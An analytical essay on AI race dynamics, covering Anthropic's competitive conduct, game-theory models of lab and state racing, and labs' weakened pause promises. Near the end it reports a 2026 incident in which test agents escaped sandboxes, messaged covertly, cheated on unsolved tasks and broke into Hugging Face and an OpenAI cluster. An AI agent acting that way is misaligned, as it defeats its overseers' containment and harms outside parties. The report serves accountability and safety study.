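CA23 accepts that Anthropic has probably led some competitors to improve their safety practices in ways they otherwise would not have. Nobody has measured how much danger this removed. Published policies are easy to count, but judging whether Anthropic does good on balance requires an estimate of how much those policies lowered the risk from rivals' most powerful models.

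### Did Anthropic make the race faster?

In its early years Anthropic tried not to speed up the race. It held back the first Claude, and in 2023 Amodei said that the company had not caused the rush that followed ChatGPT. Some early supporters understood its leaders to have promised that Anthropic would not push the frontier of capability at all. The company does not appear to have published a promise in those words, and people who heard its leaders in private remember the conversations differently.

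Anthropic's message to investors was different. In a pitch document that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023, it described a plan to spend about $1 billion on a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than GPT-4 on most common tests.

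Rivals have copied Anthropic's products at least as readily as its safety practices. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software from a programmer's command line, in February 2025. OpenAI released a competing tool in April, and Google did in June. If a leading company's example can get others to adopt better safety practices, it can also get them to develop AI faster, and customers reward a better coding agent more reliably than a better safety policy.

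Competition between labs can also lower safety standards rather than raise them. When one lab loosens its safety commitments, it can develop models faster, which gives its rivals a reason to loosen theirs. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes this as a vicious cycle.

By 2026 Anthropic was adding to the commercial pressure it also faced. In October Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed recent actions by the company that he thought were hard to reconcile with its warnings. They included deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, a team designing its own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business decisions made before he called for a slower pace. That may clear him of hypocrisy, but the computing power has the same effect regardless of when he ordered it. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott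 and Hendrycks, 2026), the company's initial public offering in November was the largest ever, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its new shareholders will presumably expect it to grow.

Amodei argues that Anthropic has also made choices that cost it money. He cites the 2026 delay of Claude Mythos, strict biological filters, support for controls on chip exports and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, but thinks circumstances partly forced several of them. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* is closer to the cynics' view, and notes that Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards, only two months after withholding Mythos. The safeguards may have justified the release. In any case, such sacrifices are better evidence that the company cares about safety than that it has slowed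 anyone down.

The evidence isn't enough to estimate the total speed-up. Google and OpenAI were already spending heavily, and within months others would have done much of what Anthropic did first. A speed-up of 21 months seems unlikely, but six months over the company's lifetime is easy to imagine, and that would roughly cancel the gain if Anthropic's own risk were 25%.

### Influence on law

A lab could do more good by helping to pass one strong law than by setting any number of good examples, because a law binds rivals that don't care about their reputation. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) describes influence over legislation as a large part of Anthropic's reason for leading, because success gives it a place in policy discussions in Washington.

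Anthropic's record on AI regulation is mixed. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks, then gave the amended version lukewarm support before the governor vetoed it. In 2025 it endorsed a milder California law, SB 53, and Amodei says it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It has also disagreed with other big technology companies over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

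In October 2026 Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with lawmakers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The government presumably could not have blocked a model over a danger that nobody could yet show to be imminent. The draft would also have overridden significant parts of state law. Hashim thought it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and said it arguably made dangerous models harder to stop than they are today.

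Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that lawmakers treat such a draft as the company's request. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised to revise it. By late November Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas. So the company does respond to criticism, but in this case outsiders were pushing it toward higher standards.

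### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The center had also organized the 2023 warning about extinction that Amodei signed. The signers of the new statement accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could concentrate power and escape human control. They also accuse the company of using its safety image to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

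Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the Center for AI Safety also said Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, directly attacked Anthropic's view of how careful it is, warning of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

More than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Christopher Kutz, the philosopher who argued that each airman was accountable for the bombing of Dresden. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic's image is misleading and still disagree about what the company should do.

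Amodei had answered similar complaints in October, when he defended the changes to Anthropic's safety policy as necessary for flexibility and admitted mistakes over the draft bill. A defender can accept much of the charge and still think that Anthropic should compete. A company can be unsafe and still be safer than the alternatives, and the signers do not claim that the risk would fall if Anthropic closed. The statement therefore does more damage to the company's reputation than to the case for competing. But the race to the top depends on that reputation, because rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic if recruits and customers stop believing that it is different.

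### Racing in order to pause

CA23 argues that Anthropic's conduct reveals a different plan from the one the company describes. According to the paper, Anthropic intends to race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause and use its lead to make AI safe, and then gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would end the danger from everyone else's AI.

The critique includes a fair case for the plan. Few people have proposed a complete route to lasting safety, commercial success helps a company influence policy, and the plan might be the best one if AI models were very unlikely to turn against people. But CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have a lead of less than a month to use for safety work. If that work lowers the risk by a tenth each year, one month would cut a 15% risk by only about 0.13 percentage points.

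Research might go much faster with a very capable model to study and to help, as Bostrom expects. At ten times the normal speed, the month would be worth about 1.3 points, which is useful but hardly a solution. Amodei would also reject the description, since he writes that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. CA23 infers a motive from behavior, but a company that only wanted to sell the best product would behave in much the same way.

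### Could safety work make things worse?

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raise a stranger objection in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

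Their argument about AI has four premises. A serious safety failure, which they define as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people, will happen at some point. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse people should expect the result to be. Safety work postpones the first failure until AI is more powerful. And nobody should do something they expect to make things worse. For example, suppose that AI doubles in power each year and deaths rise in proportion. If safety work delays a failure that would have killed 10,000 people by three years, it kills 80,000.

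If this is right, a lab's care is a reason for it not to join the race. A careless rival might have an early accident that frightened people, while the careful lab made its models reliable enough for hospitals and armies to depend on. Training on human judgments fits this pattern well, since it was a safety technique that helped make chatbots worth selling.

Cappelen and colleagues consider the optimistic reply that failure isn't certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that it gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as hitting the center of a dartboard is harder than hitting the board. Causing damage doesn't require such precision. Even if safety kept pace with the danger, a temporary lapse would eventually lead to disaster. Others might accept that AI will fail but try to limit the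 damage, or hope that its benefits and the lessons of failure outweigh the harm.

The argument works best against measures that make a dangerous system easier to use. It is much weaker against measures that slow or stop development, such as outside evaluators who can raise an alarm or a rule that delays the next model. It also loses its force once AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, because a later failure could hardly kill more people. Cappelen and colleagues accept a version of this limit. Anyone certain that AI development will end in failure has a better reason to oppose building AI than to build it carelessly.

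People also can't rely on learning the right lesson from small failures. After Claude hacked outsiders during a test, Anthropic told Congress that the cause was best understood as a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, though it later backed away from that explanation.

### Careful labs replace workers too

Estimates of how much a careful lab reduces the risk of catastrophe don't count the loss of work. Lowering that risk from 30% to 25% would be an enormous achievement, but it would not save paralegals' jobs. A careful lab trains its models to do people's jobs just as a careless one does, and employers may hand work over sooner to a model they trust.

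If the lab also speeds up the field, people lose their pay earlier. For the 10 million office workers in the earlier example, bringing the technology forward by six months would cost them about $312 billion in wages. They could lose this income even if the lab's presence made everyone safer.

In principle, a race to the top could help these workers if one lab compensated them generously and embarrassed the others into doing the same. Amodei lists a contribution of 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund among the company's costly choices. At the valuation of $1.5 trillion, that stock would be worth about $75 billion, or what all American workers together earn in a day and a half.

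## Why is it hard for one lab to hold back alone?

A careful lab can lower the risk only if it stays careful once it is competing, but safety work takes time that rivals may use to get ahead. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this pressure. Trust between labs solves the problem in one model but makes no difference in the other.

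### Two games

Suppose two equal labs each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6 units of benefit and nothing goes wrong. A lab that races alone gets 10 and leaves its rival 2. If both race, each gets 5. But if anyone races, there is some chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. With a 20% chance of disaster, the average results are as follows, with Lab A's result first in each pair:

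| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | 6, 6 | 1.6, 8 |
| Lab A races | 8, 1.6 | 4, 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Lab A does better by racing whether Lab B holds back (8 rather than 6) or races (4 rather than 1.6). Lab B reasons the same way, so both race and get 4 each, when they could have had 6 each if both had held back. Trust doesn't help, because a lab that was sure its rival would hold back would still prefer to race.

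If the chance of disaster is 50%, the results change:

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Lab A races | 5, 1 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave to chase a hare. As in the middle range of Grace's game, each lab should now do whatever it expects the other to do. Racing together and holding back together are both equilibria, meaning that neither lab can gain by changing its choice alone. Lab A should hold back if it is more than 60% confident that Lab B will. If the risk were 70%, Lab A would need to be only 23% confident.

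With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk passes 40%. If winning alone were worth 7 instead of 10, the threshold would be 14%. The threshold is also lower if a disaster is worse than getting nothing. It is 10% for a lab that counts a disaster as a loss of 30 units, and 4% for one that counts it as a loss of 90.

Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). His figure covers AI as a whole, not a single race, but a risk of that size could put Anthropic in either game, depending on whether its leaders count a catastrophe as lost business or as billions of deaths.

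Both tables assume that two labs racing are no more dangerous than one. If the second lab adds even a little risk, holding back alone can be the better choice. Suppose one lab racing creates a 50% risk of disaster, and the other lab counts a disaster as a loss of 90. The other lab should then stay out if joining would raise the risk by more than about 1.6 percentage points. So a leader who says his lab would gain nothing by holding back alone is assuming either that its racing would add almost no risk or that a disaster would not be much worse than losing.

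After Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzed a game in which two firms can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances. When the danger is low, the firms race, and two equally advanced firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt. When the danger is high enough, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Patience and faster progress in safety research both favor pacing, but the firms may still race even if safety research can move almost as fast as they can develop AI.

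### Racing to the Precipice

Real labs can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far competing teams would cut precautions to win. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. Its system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

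A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". An e of 0 means the team does not mind who wins, and an e of 1 means it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Each of the n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × se/µ. It also runs an extra risk of disaster, but only if it wins, so the cost is ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

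s = µ/(en)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. In the formula, teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when enmity is higher. They take more precautions when µ is large, because cutting corners then rarely makes up for a lack of skill.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take greater risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins and needs only enough speed to stay ahead of the second. It chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, up to a maximum of 1. With µ at 2, these rules give the following chances of disaster:

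| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race in the model is always safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. A team that knows it is only just ahead has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing has to allow for the many cases in which cutting corners would not change who wins. But full knowledge is not always the most dangerous case. With two teams, µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities.

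More teams usually mean more danger, which is a problem for a safety-minded lab that wants to join. In the model, with enmity at 0.5 and no information, adding a fifth team raises the risk from zero to 20%. But the model assumes that the newcomer cares no more about safety than the others, which safety-minded founders would dispute.

The teams themselves lose when they don't take full precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model for firms and gives a formula for their average payoff. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and full information, each team's expected payoff is about 0.07. If they all took complete precautions, it would be 0.2, about three times as much. A promise by the winner to share its profits could lower enmity by making it less bad to lose.

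The model makes simplifying assumptions: the race ends when somebody builds the first powerful AI, no team can drop out, and a disaster is no worse for a team than getting nothing. Still, it describes one real danger well. Frontier labs in the United States are often only a few months apart, and each can tell from public tests roughly where the others stand. In the model, a leader in that position takes very few precautions.

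A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, qualifies the result about knowledge. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, which reduces the danger, but those who learn that they are close may start cutting corners on safety. Outside evaluators who publish what each lab can do could therefore calm a race or intensify it, depending on what they find.

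Other models change who suffers from a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), safe development is slower and more expensive, but a lab that cuts corners risks a setback that falls mainly on itself. That gives it some reason to be careful, though it has much less reason to guard against a catastrophe that harms everyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this weaker incentive to prevent shared harm from impatience and the desire to win. For a trillion-dollar company, a 1% risk of extinction means an average loss of $10 billion to shareholders and an average of 80 million deaths. A company that counted only its shareholders' loss would go much too fast even if it had no rivals.

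There is also a little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested human participants in a simplified race and found that falling behind led to unsafe development. If labs behave the same way, the most dangerous one may be a company that used to lead.

### The Manhattan Trap

Governments can end up in the same kind of race. In 2024 a commission that advises the U.S. Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the beliefs that motivate such a race are also the best reasons to avoid it.

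They identify two of these beliefs. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. Katzke and Futerman accept both for the sake of argument and draw three consequences from them:

- Other nuclear powers would expect to lose their ability to deter an attack, so they would have reason to strike the leader's data centers before it finished.
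- AI could give such an advantage only if it improved extremely fast, which is when people would find it hardest to control. A system able to defeat another superpower's military would also threaten its own makers.
- The few people in charge of the system would have as much power over their own country as over its enemies, so a democracy could win the race and stop being one.

A race would therefore be a stag hunt, which Katzke and Futerman call a "trust dilemma". In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will, so they say inspections would not have to be perfect.

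A government might race even if it fears losing control of its own system. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of a system they build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they think both outcomes are equally terrible, building looks like the better choice. But if building also brought a risk of devastating war of a little more than 10%, it would look worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing also makes an opponent more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

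This is a strong reply to anyone who holds both beliefs, but many people hold neither. An official who expects AI to strengthen the economy gradually has less reason to fear a Chinese attack and may think moderate racing is safe. Katzke and Futerman also expect that governments can tell a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI. That is doubtful now that labs sell their most advanced models to businesses and use the same models for research.

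The argument is weaker for companies than for countries. OpenAI will not use military force against Anthropic, and a lab that comes second may still make a lot of money. If a lab's leaders think mainly about market share, their situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

### When employers race

AI can trap companies in a race to replace their staff even if it never endangers anyone's life. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) starts from the fact that workers are also customers. An employer that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, but every company in the industry shares the sales lost when that worker spends less.

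To illustrate their model, suppose seven equal firms pay workers $100 a day for jobs that AI could do for $30. Replacing a worker saves a firm $70 a day. The worker recovers 30% of the lost pay from other work or benefits. Because workers spend half their income on the industry's products, the industry loses $35 a day in sales, but the firm that replaced the worker bears only a seventh of that loss, or $5.

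Some jobs are harder to automate than others. If the extra cost of automating a job rises by $1 a day with each additional 1% of jobs automated, a firm that looks only at its own profits will automate 65% of jobs, the point where that cost reaches $65 a day. If the seven firms could decide together, they would stop at 35%. Their profit would then rise by about $6.10 a day per original job, compared with $1.60 when they act separately, and fewer workers would lose their pay.

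Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider the case where every job is equally easy to automate. If the sales lost per automated job exceed the savings, every firm replaces its whole workforce, and all earn lower profits than if none had automated anything. This is a true prisoner's dilemma because each firm does best by automating, no matter what the others do, so neither trust nor a voluntary agreement would help.

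The problem gets worse with more competitors, because each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and stop at 35%. Better AI also makes the problem worse, because each firm hopes to use it to take customers from the others, but none succeeds when they all use it.

Their remedy is a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that competitors lose when a firm automates it. In the example, that is $30 a day per job, which would bring automation back down to 35%. Governments could spend the revenue on retraining, and the tax could fall as more workers found new jobs. A universal basic income would support people but would not change what a firm saves by replacing one more worker. A tax on profits would not change the firm's decision either, because the most profitable choice before tax is also the most profitable after it. Giving workers shares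 would help somewhat, but firms would not do it voluntarily, because a firm in the example would get back only about seven cents in sales for each extra dollar it shared with its workers.

The recommended tax is as large as the price of the AI, whereas the House bill on AI companies would start at 2% or 3%. But the size of the problem depends on the basic model's assumption that business owners spend none of their gains in the industry, which may be wrong. If they spend or invest those gains there, much of the lost demand could return, though the paper finds that some of the problem would remain. Governments could also support total spending in other ways. And if displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little.

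If the model is right, labs can't defend displacement by pointing out that employers freely choose it, because employers might be better off if they all replaced fewer workers. But a lab that refused to sell AI for replacing workers would probably lose the sale to another lab.

### Investors and computing bills

Anthropic's record stock market debut shows how large the financial pressure has become. The company raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its shares sold for $83 and closed their first day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Its revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion. At that rate, investors were paying about 26 times a year's revenue, which makes sense only if they expect enormous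 growth.

The company also has to pay for the computing power it has ordered. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion of the total even if it doesn't use the capacity, though only as they provide it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Its customers, however, can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If Anthropic stopped improving its models and its customers moved to a rival, it would still owe the money.

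Investors have tolerated talk of a slowdown so far. Anthropic suggested a joint slowdown in June, days after filing confidentially to go public (Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters*, 2026). Amodei called for pacing in September, and the prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but investors still bought a record amount of stock.

Anthropic's successful share sale is weak evidence of how investors would react if one lab stopped and the others continued, because Anthropic had not offered to slow down much by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the company would adopt most of its pacing proposals only if the whole industry did. He also interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. When Anthropic's quarterly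 growth slowed to 45%, estimates of its value on prediction markets fell by only about 4%, but the company was still growing very fast.

### What shareholders can demand

The law gives company directors more freedom to hold back than people often assume. Courts rarely second-guess ordinary business decisions, and directors could defend a delay as a way to avoid lawsuits or protect the company's reputation. But in 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the controlling owners of Craigslist, a classified-ads site, partly because they had openly put serving its users ahead of shareholder value.

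Anthropic has even more freedom because it is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's business has had the same legal form since 2025. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may pay less for Anthropic's stock because of this status.

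This status lets a lab hold back but hardly forces it to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over whether the directors struck the right balance, and in a listed company those suing must together hold about $2 million of stock. A paralegal who loses her job to Claude can't sue on those grounds, even though the directors are supposed to consider her interests.

Ordinary shareholders also can't vote Anthropic's leaders out. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects a majority of the board, and a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Before the sale, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that if Anthropic went public, it would have to either put shareholders first or give some shares more voting power. Anthropic chose the second option. But shareholders can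 still sell, and a falling share price would make it harder to raise money or pay staff in stock.

### Staff and the government

Staff can put more immediate pressure on a lab than shareholders can. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees then threatened to quit and join Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to change the company's direction, but it could not do so and keep most of the staff.

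A lab that stopped training new models might lose researchers who wanted to work on the most advanced systems, and they would take their knowledge with them. Rivals will pay heavily to hire them. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff $100 million signing bonuses. Anthropic's employees also have formal power. Mowshowitz notes that they and the founders can together overrule the trust that elects most of the board.

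But staff can also leave because their lab refuses to hold back, as Saunders did at OpenAI and Coxon at Anthropic. A lab that slowed down might attract people like them. Nobody knows whether it would gain more researchers than it lost.

The U.S. government wants American companies to stay ahead of China, and it has shown it will punish a lab for refusing to cooperate. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labeled it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of serious harm to its reputation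 and lost sales.

Anthropic completed the largest stock sale in history nine months after this dispute, so a lab can refuse the government something important and survive. But the dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's models, so it does not show what would happen to a lab that stopped making stronger ones.

### Which pressures did the labs choose?

Competition is the pressure a lab can least control. Anthropic cannot stop OpenAI from releasing a better model or make customers stay with a worse one. It also did not choose to have a hostile government. For both reasons, a lab that holds back alone is likely to lose ground.

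Anthropic chose many of the other pressures it faces. Nobody forced it to go public. In June it wrote that its filing gave it "the option to go public", and by October it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to Mowshowitz. It also signed contracts for computing power after years of warning about what that power might create. When a company takes on such bills and then says it can't afford to stop, its own decisions are part of the reason.

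A defender would answer that a lab needs huge amounts of computing power to stay at the frontier, and that suppliers won't build data centers without firm orders. That is true, but a lab takes on these commitments because it has decided to compete. Many of them are justified if that decision is, but a lab cannot use them to justify continuing to compete if the decision was unjustified.

The bills are also less of an obstacle to a pause than their size suggests. If Anthropic stopped training stronger models, it could still sell the ones it has. At its July–September rate, that would bring in about $67 billion a year, nearly enough to cover the $70.7 billion in computing payments due in the first 12 months, though not salaries and other costs. Even if half its customers left immediately, its $131 billion would cover that year's computing shortfall more than three times over. A six-month pause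 would be expensive but affordable. A permanent stop would be much harder to afford, because the computing payments average about $117 billion a year from late 2027 through 2030. Anthropic would then need to win back its customers, rent the capacity to someone else or persuade its suppliers to accept less.

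## What have labs done with their promises to stop or slow down?

Since 2018, the leading American labs have made several written promises to stop, hold back or step aside under certain conditions. They weakened some of these promises as the conditions came closer to being met, but in 2026 two of the labs did hold back some training.

### Early promises

OpenAI made the most generous promise. It wrote in its 2018 charter that if a safety-minded project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI has never said that a rival met this condition. It came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when its board had just dismissed Sam Altman and reportedly asked Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which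 he declined to do.

The clause could arguably apply to Anthropic now. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that models able to do most or all jobs might be one or two years away, and in November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's best public model ahead of OpenAI's. But OpenAI decides which rivals count as safety-minded. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) also reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke of the arrival of AGI when they released GPT-6 Astra in September. If OpenAI reached AGI first, the clause does not require it to assist anyone.

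In its first responsible scaling policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models became more dangerous than its safety procedures could handle. It never announced a pause under this rule. When Claude Opus 4 approached the policy's third danger level in May 2025, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards for that level, so the policy didn't require a pause. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed that level's security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the model.

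At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and a dozen other companies promised to write safety policies. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their limits. This second promise made no exception for what competitors did, but each company set its own limits.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

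In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise with a weaker one. It now promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" if it has a significant lead over its rivals and cannot make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may continue once it no longer believes it has such a lead. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and a plan for its safety work.

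Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had not introduced the strong rules that the company had hoped its example would encourage. And a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that the most dangerous models need, such as protection against theft by the best-equipped states. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that promises by one company made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

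The third reason is hard to accept as grounds for dropping the promise, because the promise was supposed to make the company pause if it could not provide the necessary safeguards. A defender could reply that a promise Anthropic would be very reluctant to keep was dangerous too, since it would tempt staff to interpret worrying test results as harmless. Withdrawing the promise was more honest than quietly breaking it. Still, the company had benefited from the promise's effect on its reputation for more than two years, and withdrew it when keeping it was becoming difficult.

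The new promise also can't delay AI by much. A company that stops only while it is ahead can't pause for longer than its lead, and American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Exceptions for what rivals do

Anthropic had already written in the October 2024 version of its safety policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This is the replaceability argument. Anthropic added that if it did so, it would have to admit how dangerous AI had become and press the U.S. government to act.

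OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it handles dangerous models. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce any adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other lab. OpenAI does not appear to have used this exception.

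OpenAI's exception requires a rival to release a risky system, but Google DeepMind's is broader and could apply if rivals simply failed to adopt similar rules. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that it might "put on hold further deployment or development" if a model neared a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, it warned that its adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether "organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

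Each exception is reasonable for a single lab, since a strict safeguard at one company protects few people if criminals can use another company's model. Together, the exceptions let the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. If xAI released a model that could help make a biological weapon, for example, OpenAI could loosen its safeguards to slightly above xAI's level, and Anthropic and Google could then cite two competitors instead of one to justify loosening theirs.

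### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. Each AI agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents found a way to leave one another messages in a service for installing software, then used the same service to get online. METR (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that communicated this way, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

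The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the attack. While looking for answers, the agents used login details they had found on the public internet to break into Hugging Face's servers, and they later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

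A promise to stop when a model becomes dangerous is of little use if the company doesn't notice the danger, and OpenAI missed signs of it before the agents breached Hugging Face. An internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access in late May. After an outage in early July, the company rebuilt the software service and resumed testing without understanding what the agents had been doing. It was already monitoring many of its training runs, but not these tests. OpenAI later concluded that the improved monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

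### The summer pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back training twice in the second half of 2026:

| Lab | Length | What it held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks from late July, longer for its largest run | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack and a new model's hacking ability |
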